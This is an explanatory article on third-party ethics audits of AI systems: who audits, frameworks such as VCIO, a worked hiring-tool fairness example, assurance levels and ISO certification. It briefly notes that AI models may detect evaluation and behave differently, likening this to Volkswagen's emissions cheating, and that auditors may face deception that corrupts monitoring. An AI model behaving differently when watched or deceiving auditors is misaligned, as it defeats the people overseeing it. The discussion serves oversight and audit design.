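# Third-party ethics audits of AI systems: who may audit, and against which framework

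## What an ethics audit is and who takes part in it

In an ethics audit of artificial intelligence (AI), an auditor systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated ethical criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria may concern fair treatment of different groups, the protection of personal data, or whether people can learn why a system decided against them and contest the decision. Employers, lenders, hospitals and governments use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, most of whom cannot inspect the software. An auditor examines it more closely than they can.

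Auditing is far older than AI, and its general definition still applies. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency, reproduces the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of gathering evidence and judging how far the thing examined satisfies the audit criteria. A judgment made without such criteria is only an opinion. Independence here requires only that auditors not be responsible for the thing they examine, so a company's own staff can audit a product that their colleagues built.

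Writers on AI often use "audit" more loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, complains that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its terms more precisely. Verifying means confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training, and evaluating means measuring or analysing a property of a system or its maker. An assessment is any activity that does either. An audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives others grounds to believe that the company's information is accurate or that it meets a standard.

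### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by who conducts them and for whom. In ISO's scheme, an organisation conducts a first-party audit of itself or has someone do so on its behalf. Customers, or others with an interest in the organisation, conduct second-party audits. External, independent bodies such as certification firms and government agencies conduct third-party audits.

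*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the scheme to AI. A company's ethics team that tests the company's own product is a first-party auditor. A public agency that checks a facial recognition system for bias as a condition of buying it is a second party, and the US Food and Drug Administration is a third party when it reviews a medical AI tool before the tool reaches the market. The distinction also matters in law. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that Article 43 of the EU's AI Act provides for either an internal check by the provider or a check by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

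Sources classify hired consultants differently. Suppose a company pays an outside firm to audit its recruitment software. If the result is for the company's own use, ISO counts the work as an internal audit, even though outsiders did it; ERA reproduces a 2024 ISO text that makes this explicit. If the firm is independent and issues a certificate for others to rely on, it is a third party. Bogen, however, classifies any reviewer with a contractual relationship to the auditee (the company under audit) as a second party, and Raji and colleagues observe that usage varies.

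This disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about a real worry that a paying client can influence the result. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as an example of what can go wrong when the audited company controls publication. An advantage of ISO's usage is that it separates the question of whether the auditor is independent of the company and its customers from the question of who pays the fee. A third-party auditor may still want the company to hire it again. Bogen therefore treats independence as a matter of degree, which depends on who chooses the systems and the questions, whether the findings are published, and whether the auditor wants a lasting relationship with the company.

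### What auditors examine, and against what

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the research, sorts audits by the criteria they apply. Technical audits test properties such as accuracy and robustness. Legal audits test compliance with the law. For example, one research team audited Facebook's ad delivery system and found that it violated rules on political advertising. Ethics-based audits use voluntary principles to assess what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties. In 2021, for example, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an independent auditor to examine whether its use of AI in drug development followed the ethics principles it had published.

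The borders are blurry, as Mökander concedes. An auditor needs technical tests to find out if a system discriminates, whether the rule against discrimination comes from a statute or a company's code. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, turning an ethical concern into a legal criterion. Safety and security also overlap with ethics but don't cover all of it. The audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 deal with misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, so a good result would not establish that a lending model treats applicants justly.

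Some audits examine a system from the outside, by feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs. This method comes from social science. In a 2004 experiment that Mökander recounts, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were alike except for the names. The résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks. An auditor can test a recruitment algorithm with similar pairs of applications.

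Other audits examine the organisation: how it trains its staff, assembles its data, tests a system before release and watches it afterwards. Mökander calls the first approach narrow and the second broad, and argues for combining them. A narrow audit can often go ahead without the company's cooperation, and it can show that a system treats two groups differently, but it may leave the cause unknown. A broad audit can trace the difference to, say, unrepresentative training data, though only if the company opens its records. (What auditors may see, and how they proceed step by step, varies a great deal.)

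The word "audit" came to AI from two traditions with different aims. Modern financial auditing goes back to an 1844 British act that required company directors to give investors audited statements, and its practitioners aim to reassure. Audits in the social-science tradition are meant to expose problems. In a 2018 study in this second tradition, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial-style gender classification of photographs worked much better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Mökander counts such work as adversarial auditing. Raji and colleagues, who value it highly, note that by convention scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profit groups does not count as an audit.

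### What an ethics audit can conclude

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, prefer "ethics-based" to "ethical" auditing because the auditor checks adherence to principles chosen beforehand. Such an audit can show at most that a system or an organisation behaves consistently with those principles, which does not prove that the system is ethical. The principles may be poor, and a company that writes its own can choose ones that are easy to meet. Mökander and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation mixes principles from different sources until they justify what it already does.

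Even good principles can conflict. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 are qualified, and it selects exactly the qualified ones. The tool satisfies equality of opportunity because every qualified person gets through. But it selects 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. An auditor could correctly report either result. With these applicants, the tool could meet both criteria only by rejecting qualified people or accepting unqualified ones.

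Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, call the choice of which criterion should count fundamentally political, and they do not expect audits to settle it. On their account, an audit helps people see which values a system embodies, so that those responsible can reach a compromise that is at least publicly defensible. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and the benefit is substantial, because critics can challenge a company's definition of fairness once the company has to state it.

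An audit's conclusion also has limits that are easy to miss. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address how the company had obtained its photographs of faces, which was the subject of several legal actions. A system may also behave differently in a test than in use, sometimes by design. Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests, and Mökander and colleagues see the same risk with AI. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They use an accounting term, "expectations gap", for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors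 undertake to find out.

### The chain of roles

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a company's software for ranking job applicants. A non-profit group, the framework author, has published an assessment framework, which is a set of criteria and procedures for judging such software. Among other things, the framework requires that the seller compare selection rates between groups and that rejected applicants can ask for a human review. An audit firm tests the software and checks the records of the seller, called the auditee, against the framework. An accreditation body had already examined the audit firm to see whether its staff were competent and impartial. The hospital is a relying party because it acts on the audit's result, as is any insurer, regulator or job applicant who does the same.

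ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. In the example, the audit firm could certify the software, while the accreditation body would accredit the firm. The hospital learns nothing directly about the software from the firm's accreditation, and a competent firm can certify a product against undemanding criteria. Not every audit leads to a certificate, since a company may want an audit purely for internal purposes.

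ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company's ISO certificate comes from a separate certification body. These bodies do not have to be accredited, and ISO says that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable.

In AI audits, these roles are rarely filled so clearly. Accounting firms such as PwC and Deloitte have developed their own frameworks for clients, and so has ForHumanity, a volunteer organisation. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents specified no auditor role. More than 66 per cent of the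 audits were concepts or proposals, so the findings reflect a young research literature more than commercial practice.

### From principles to audits

Demand for ethics audits grew out of disappointment with ethics principles. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and research groups published many such principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) reports that over 80 AI organisations had public principles, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The principles were not binding, outsiders could seldom tell whether a developer followed them, and critics spoke of "ethics washing".

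Brundage and colleagues responded in April 2020 with a proposal to move from principles to verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. Third-party auditing was the first of their ten recommendations. They argued that developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, but that secrecy also lets them escape scrutiny. An outside auditor with privileged and secure access could examine the confidential material and report whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. Researchers had discussed audits of algorithms since at least 2014, but this proposal carried weight partly because many of its authors worked at companies that such auditors would examine.

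The proposal described four possible arrangements without choosing among them: an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish, auditing wholly within government, auditing by private expert organisations, and internal auditing with some publication of the results. It expressed doubt that one licence could cover so varied a field, and it did not settle who should pay. It recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which shares some authors with the proposal, is more definite about institutions but narrower in subject. It concentrates on safety and security at the companies with the most capable systems, and it no longer includes fairness among the headline claims for auditors to check.

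Since 2020, people have disagreed about who should be allowed to audit AI systems and whether auditors should work from one framework or several. Advocates of a common standard want all auditors to apply the same criteria and accreditation bodies to vouch for their competence, much as they already do for auditors of ISO's management standards. Pluralists would rather have several frameworks compete, because they believe ethical values legitimately differ between organisations and societies. Supporters of state supervision, which is the issue in the audit laws of 2026, want governments to authorise the auditors and keep the power to punish, as Mökander and Floridi recommend. Others look to researchers and civil-society groups whom the company does not hire, as a guard against audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look better than it is. *Addressing the regulatory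 gap* (2024) takes this position.

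## How an ethics audit is carried out

Ethics auditors work in roughly the same order as financial auditors: they plan, gather and test evidence, and report. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) found this pattern in interviews with 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries. Within those stages, auditors agree the scope with the company, turn broad values into criteria they can check, collect documents, talk to people and test the system. How they carry out these steps varies widely, and some do not test the system at all.

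### Agreeing the scope

Schiff and colleagues distinguish governance audits, which look broadly at an organisation, from algorithmic audits, which look narrowly at particular systems. Of the 23 organisations, ten did governance audits, five did algorithmic audits, four did both, and the other four sold testing software. Auditors negotiated the scope with their clients, often while the work was under way, and an audit could take from a few weeks to more than a year.

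AstraZeneca's 2021 audit shows why scope is hard to settle. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. The company's November 2020 principles require its AI to be secure, explainable, fair and accountable, among other things. A professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name, conducted the audit.

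AstraZeneca first had to decide which of its systems counted as AI. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians worried that a wide one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years, and one manager objected that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. The company settled on a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

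The list was practical, but it didn't give the company a complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the company to identify and select the projects to examine closely. Auditors in that position can report on the projects they saw, but they can't rule out that the company left out worse ones.

Software from suppliers caused a similar problem. The auditors asked how AstraZeneca had collected and cleaned its training data, but neither they nor the company had full access to this information for bought-in systems. One employee had asked an external partner for the data and didn't get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company whose rules cover only its own systems may end up outsourcing its most sensitive projects. An employer that buys hiring software also has limited access, since the vendor holds most of the evidence.

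### From values to observable facts

Nobody can check "fairness" or "transparency" directly. A method for making such words checkable comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). The group consisted mainly of German researchers and engineers, and its method takes its name, VCIO, from four levels:

- **Values** are general ethical concerns that should guide action, such as transparency.
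- **Criteria** define when a system fulfils or violates a value.
- **Indicators** are signs that a criterion is met, which auditors need because they usually can't observe the criterion itself.
- **Observables** are the facts, graded from best to worst, that an auditor can establish for each indicator.

One of the group's examples starts with transparency as the value. One criterion for transparency is that the developer discloses where its data came from, and an indicator is whether anyone has documented the data's origin. The best observable is comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with a record of each version of the data sets. A weaker one is logging through an intermediary such as the data supplier, and the worst is no logging. An auditor can examine files to find out which applies.

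The method is orderly, but it depends on value judgements. The group stresses that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, so people must make a new judgement at each step. It gives the example of a lake. Everyone may agree that the water should be of good quality, but residents who drink it and people who fish in it will choose different criteria. Both can use the phosphate level as an indicator, yet a lower level is better for the drinkers than for the fish. Even with a perfect phosphate measurement, an auditor could not tell whether the lake was in a good state until someone had chosen between the two uses.

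The group also separates describing a system from deciding whether it is acceptable. It proposed a label, modelled on the energy labels on household appliances, that would grade a system on six values. Regulators or buyers would decide which grades to require, depending on how much harm the system could do and how far people depended on its decisions. They might require high grades for a system that makes decisions about people's livelihoods and no grade for a factory's internal scheduling tool.

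*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), a later technical specification from the German engineering association VDE, contains much more detailed tables and grades most indicators on a scale from A to G. One indicator is whether the developer has metrics for tracking fairness. To get an A, the developer must have several metrics that fit its own definition of fairness throughout the system's life, and must have worked them out with the affected groups and opened them to the public. A developer with no metric gets a G. Other fairness indicators cover the working conditions of people who label training data and the energy supply of data centres.

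The fairness grade mostly describes how seriously and openly a developer measures fairness. A developer could earn an A for its metrics under any definition of fairness if it consulted the right people and documented its reasons. The specification sets no minimum grades, and several of the typical metrics it lists can conflict with each other.

### A hiring tool that passes and fails

Suppose an auditor examines software that decides which job applicants advance to an interview. The vendor supplies these records from one recruitment round:

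| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants who advanced | 100 (50%) | 76 (38%) |
| Qualified applicants | 120 | 92 |
| Qualified applicants who advanced | 90 (75%) | 69 (75%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 80 | 108 |
| Unqualified applicants who advanced | 10 (12.5%) | 7 (6.5%) |

The auditor may begin by comparing the selection rates of women and men across all applicants. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. New York City's hiring-tool law requires auditors to calculate ratios of this kind. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice under which a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of possible discrimination.

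An auditor who uses equality of opportunity as the criterion looks only at the qualified applicants. Of the 120 qualified men, 90 advanced, and of the 92 qualified women, 69 did. Both rates are 75 per cent, so the tool passes. The two results are compatible because 60 per cent of the men were qualified, compared with 46 per cent of the women.

Whether the second result excuses the first depends on who decided that an applicant was qualified, and how. If "qualified" means that the applicant held a licence that the job legally requires, the test is reasonable. But if the vendor inferred qualification from past managers' ratings of similar people, any prejudice in those ratings is already in the table, and the equal 75 per cent rates would hide it. Employers also seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

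Hauschke and Hildebrandt also list the equal distribution of false positives as one of the usual fairness metrics. A false positive here is an unqualified applicant who advances. Unqualified men were almost twice as likely to advance as unqualified women, so the tool fails this metric too, because of a disparity that neither of the other calculations shows.

The verdict can also depend on very few people. If four more women had advanced, the impact ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the tool would have met the four-fifths rule. If those four had been unqualified, the equal-opportunity result would have stayed at 75 per cent for both groups. A vendor that knew the tests in advance could pass both by advancing a few more unqualified women, without judging anyone more accurately. Mökander and Floridi refer to this sort of problem when they cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure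 stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

An auditor should settle the criterion, and the reasons for it, before seeing the results. In practice, the client often makes the final decision. Schiff and colleagues report that some auditors built alternative models with less bias or better performance, but let the client decide which model and thresholds to use.

### Documents and interviews

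Much of an ethics audit consists of reading documents and interviewing staff. At AstraZeneca, the auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and then looked more deeply at selected projects. They interviewed key decision-makers and sampled documentation. They preferred open questions, such as what evidence staff had that a system was fair, to yes-or-no checklists. One auditor told researchers that the most useful information came from listening to an answer and following it up.

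The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of people's time, although Mökander and Floridi describe it as relatively light. The auditors did no detailed review of source code, data sets or model outputs, and ran no technical tests. Some employees found this odd, and one wondered what checking that documentation was complete had to do with AI.

Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it exposes less confidential material, which makes it easier for a company to agree to, and because it can improve the procedures that will shape future systems as well as present ones. They also saw that the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and prompted departments to set up procedures. But they concede that such an audit can't verify how self-learning systems affect people over time. Their study is good evidence that a large company can go through an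 ethics audit, but it did not measure whether AstraZeneca's systems behaved better afterwards, so it is weak evidence that the audit made the company's AI more ethical.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to make interviews more systematic. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefer the word "assurance" because they associate audits with finding fault after the event, but their prototype is an ethics audit in the broad sense. It has four parts:

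- A responsibility matrix sets out who should be involved at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release.
- An interview protocol contains questions for leaders, designers, developers, the staff who introduce the system, its users and the communities it affects.
- A maturity matrix describes what lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading practice looks like on each topic. The assessor grades the process and its outcome separately.
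- A report template leads to one of four overall grades and to recommendations.

The lowest of the four overall grades means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The other three, in ascending order, are failure to meet baseline expectations, meeting them without evidence of best practice, and compliance with best practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is sensible because without one, a company could withhold information and still receive a vague but harmless-looking report.

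The team tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The team interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool largely to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and a designer said that the team had built something no one was asking for. The other was a tool that a public agency was testing for allocating housing assistance. The audit team interviewed seven people about it, including a user who wanted to know how it would affect people downstream but had no way to find out.

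Auditors who inspected only the code would probably have missed these problems. The problems also suggest that auditors should begin early, as Kim and colleagues recommend, since the firm could then have dropped the tagging tool before paying to develop it. Staff turnover is another reason to begin early, as three successive teams had worked on the housing tool and one user struggled to remember the early stages.

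The team also interviewed six experts, who mostly found the prototype comprehensive and easy to learn. Three warned of errors, for example because professionals might judge the same evidence differently, and one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party review. More seriously, the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. Some of the experts came from the team's professional network, and PwC, an accounting firm that sells AI audits, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the work.

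The team also did not interview anyone from the communities that the systems affected. One user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. Audits often leave out affected people. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance staff and only occasionally sought out members of the public, although academics and governments keep urging them to. The omission would matter for a hiring tool, because a rejected applicant may be the only person who can report that the promised human review never took place.

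Z-Inspection, a procedure that Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, relies more on discussion across disciplines. A team of specialists first establishes who wants the inspection and why, and checks its members for conflicts of interest. The team then works through scenarios of how people would use the system in its actual setting and looks for ethical tensions, which it compares with the EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI. Finally, it recommends ways to resolve the tensions. The specialists can notice problems that are not on a checklist, though their conclusions may depend heavily on who is on the team.

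### What access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor with black-box access to the hiring tool can only send inputs and read outputs. The auditor could use matched applications to show that the software scores women lower, but would need the vendor's or employer's records to calculate the impact ratio among real applicants. The equal-opportunity test requires those records and information about who was qualified.

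Records also have limits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out that researchers sometimes get only the documentation that a company or agency chooses to share. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that documents reflect intended designs and give limited insight into how safeguards perform under stress.

The Forum distinguishes three ways of checking a developer's own safety tests. In replication, outsiders run the tests again, which can expose mistakes in the original work or results that change when a question is slightly reworded. In a methodology review, outsiders examine whether a test measures what the developer thinks it does. For example, a biology quiz might measure general knowledge rather than the ability to make weapons. Reviewers can do this from documents, but they won't catch errors that appear only when the test is run.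 In a holistic review, they follow the argument from the results to the decision to release a model, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

The Forum writes about severe safety risks, but its distinctions apply equally to ethics audits. In a replication, the hiring tool's auditors would recalculate the 75 per cent from the raw records. In a methodology review, they would check whether "qualified" was defensibly defined. In a holistic review, they would consider whether equal chances for qualified applicants justified the vendor's claim that its product was fair.

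With white-box access, an auditor can examine a system's inner workings, including its weights, the numerical values it has learned. The auditor may also be able to modify the system and see what changes. With this access and the training data, the auditor can investigate why women score lower. One possible reason is that the model lowers scores for career breaks. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors sometimes need a version of a model without its safeguards to determine how much harm it could do if they failed.

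Auditors use interviews and internal records to check whether an organization follows its own rules, which they can't learn from a model's weights. For example, if a vendor's policy requires a bias test before each update, auditors could check minutes and test logs to see whether staff ran the tests. They might also learn from interviews that managers routinely overruled the results.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries to protect trade secrets and private data during an audit. Before a merger, for instance, companies let a small separate team read confidential files in an isolated "clean room". AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. But the company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare for the next round. If it refuses access without good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as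 financial auditors can.

Test results are also weaker evidence when a model shows signs of detecting that it is being evaluated, because it may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much evidence supports it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this. They designed the levels for safety and security audits of companies with frontier systems, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. A level describes the auditors' confidence rather than the company's performance, so auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards were terrible.

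| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
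| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs the company did not disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
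| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The most important change comes between the first two levels. At level 1, the auditors mostly accept the company's statements without verifying them. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They might report that they repeated the company's tests and that staff followed the release procedure for that system. They would also check that the model they examined is the one the public is using.

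Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They admit that level 1 work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields, but argue that it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be achieved by the middle of the year. They guessed that, with heavy investment in the technology, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

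The recommendation is a reasonable compromise between confidence and expense, though the authors describe their cost figures as very uncertain. But the two lower levels assume that a company is not trying to deceive its auditors, and they are unlikely to expose one that is. Such companies are among those that outsiders have most reason to worry about.

Ethics audits don't always fit this scale. The auditors at AstraZeneca had months of contact with staff, which resembles level 2, but they didn't test the systems, which even level 1 requires. An ethics auditor could still use the idea behind the scale by stating next to each conclusion whether it rests on the company's word, on documents, or on the auditor's own tests.

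### What auditors examine and report in practice

Schiff and colleagues found that working auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results). Their most common fairness tests checked for unequal outcomes between groups. Auditors paid much less attention to other ethical principles and to how a system fits into the organisation and society around it. They were better at identifying risks than at measuring them, and did even less to reduce them.

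One reason is demand. Interviewees named regulation most often as the reason companies seek an audit, followed by reputation, and the regulation they had in mind emphasises technical risks. Another reason may be that bias is easier to express as a number than, say, respect for human dignity. Some auditors were uneasy about this. One had planned to define fairness and then measure which systems were fair, but gave up the idea after reading more about it.

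Poor records restrict auditors further. Many companies could not say where their data were, how they had collected them or which models used them. Some lacked the demographic information needed for a fairness test. If an employer had never recorded applicants' sex, for example, an auditor could not produce even the first two rows of the hiring table. Several interviewees thought that their clients were not ready for an audit, and auditors spent much of their time helping clients build basic documentation.

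Almost every auditor finished by writing a technical report, almost always for readers inside the company. Publication was mostly hypothetical, and the auditors did not control it. Many had no definite measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had not considered the question until the researchers asked. A few were satisfied when the client acted on their recommendations. That is a better measure than delivering the report on time, but it doesn't establish that anyone outside the company is better off.

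These findings are somewhat dated, since the interviews took place between April and August 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act. All the auditors came from the private sector, and only 34 of the 100 people the researchers approached took part. Schiff and colleagues regard the field as in transition, with auditors writing their own templates and interpreting vague rules because nobody else had done so. Many interviewees doubted that their work was true auditing rather than consulting.

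### How long a result holds

Brundage and colleagues propose checking different evidence on different schedules, because some parts of a system and its maker change faster than others. Auditors could examine an organisation's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a system's behaviour and settings.

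They would also tie each certificate to stated conditions, such as the model version, its safety settings and the way customers use it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be invalid until an auditor had reviewed the change. Accountants have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to count as material, but there is no agreement yet on how much an AI system must change before its audit expires. If the threshold is too low, developers will need a new review after every minor update, but if it is too high, they can keep an old certificate for what is practically a new product.

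Audit criteria can become outdated. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that when the team returned to systems after a year, it often couldn't reuse its earlier metrics because the field had changed. Other systems were no longer in use.

An audit result can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the hiring tool's next round again attracts 200 men and 200 women, but this time 120 of the women are qualified, the same number as among the men. If the tool treats qualified and unqualified women as it did before, about 95 women will advance, and the impact ratio will rise from 0.76 to about 0.95. The tool now comfortably passes the four-fifths test. A vendor could truthfully advertise this result, but the tool could still fail for an employer with a different pool of applicants.

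## The case for one common standard with accredited auditors

Schiff and colleagues found auditors writing their own templates, which makes one auditor's results hard to compare with another's. Advocates of a common standard would replace these templates with one set of requirements, written by a recognised standards body and applied by accredited certifiers, as in other industries.

A common standard would let buyers compare audit results. If five companies offered a hospital hiring software, and each had passed an audit against a different framework, the hospital would have to study five sets of criteria to know whether the audits covered the same things. With a common standard, it would have to study only one.

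Sellers would save effort too. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours. If a software company's 20 customers each required an audit of that size against their own criteria, the audits would take about 40,000 hours and repeat many of the same questions. If all 20 accepted the same certificate, the company would need only one audit.

A common standard also limits framework shopping, in which a company chooses the framework or auditor most likely to give a favourable result. A company can't pick the easiest framework if its customers accept only one. It could still look for the most lenient auditor, so advocates also want auditors to be accredited.

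### Who makes the case

Most of the organisations that make this case would gain from it. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy of its requirements for AI certifiers. BSI is both the UK's national standards body and a commercial certifier, so it can sell a standard and then charge companies for certification against it. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) links its work on AI to the government's aim of expanding a £1 billion market in AI assurance. But some supporters do not sell certificates. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to the first standard written for the EU's AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC pressed for clear requirements that would strengthen consumer protection.

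BSA, a software industry association, uses the case for common standards to argue against compulsory audits. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* compares AI with two fields where auditing is well established. In finance, US law requires listed companies to have their accounts independently audited against accepted accounting standards, and a dedicated board inspects the auditors and disciplines those who break the rules. In cybersecurity, audits are mostly voluntary, but customers often ask suppliers for a certificate under a well-known standard.

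BSA argues that AI auditing lacks three things these fields have:

- comprehensive standards for AI systems and for audits of them
- a robust system for governing auditors' professional conduct
- enough qualified auditors, test data and computing power.

It adds that audits expose confidential information and that small companies would struggle to pay for them. It concludes that governments should not require third-party audits until there are international standards to audit against. It recommends that, until then, companies assess the impact of their own systems and regulators ask for those assessments when they investigate.

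The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration supports the point about standards. BSA quotes it as lamenting the "current dearth of consensus technical standards". But the agency still recommended third-party requirements for high-risk uses of AI, so it evidently did not think the gap justified waiting. BSA's members include companies that would have to undergo the audits, and BSA has opposed audit bills in California.

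Part of BSA's argument is also out of date, because BSA made it when the international rules for AI certifiers were only a draft. ISO has since published them, and certifiers have gained accreditation under them. BSA's argument is stronger on standards for testing the AI systems themselves, most of which do not yet exist. But waiting for those standards could delay them further, because people learn what an audit standard should contain partly by doing audits.

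### The chain of standards

The international system has several layers, and each has its own standard.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | A certifier |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of any kind of management system | An accreditation body |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | An accreditation body |
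| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Accreditation bodies from other countries |

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must, for example, assess how its AI systems could affect people, decide how to deal with the risks, check whether its measures work and correct them if they don't. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from ANAB, the main US accreditation body, explains that the system's design depends on the organisation's objectives, size and structure, and on whether it makes AI or only uses it. A hospital and a software company could therefore both comply while using very different procedures.

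ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems, including those for AI, information security and food safety. For example, a certifier may not sell a client advice on building its management system and then certify the result. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules on conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge that auditors need, and the conditions for suspending a certificate, according to the contents list published by ISO (2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that specific competence criteria are needed because the certification market is new.

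The rules on audit time are particularly useful against auditor shopping. Certifiers compete for clients, and they can easily lower their prices by spending fewer days on the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how much time an audit should take, which gives accreditation bodies a definite requirement to check, although it can't ensure that auditors use the time well.

Accreditation bodies have to meet ISO/IEC 17011, and teams from accreditation bodies in other countries evaluate whether they do. Those that pass can join an arrangement under which members recognise one another's accreditations. A certificate issued under US accreditation should then be acceptable to a buyer in Japan without a second audit. In January 2026, a single organisation called Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the functions of the two international associations that had run these arrangements,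 according to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individual professionals.

No higher authority oversees the accreditation bodies in this system. They evaluate each other, and all of them have an interest in keeping accreditation respected, which gives them a reason to expose a careless member but also to avoid a public scandal. Accredited bodies have missed serious problems in other industries.

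### From application to accreditation

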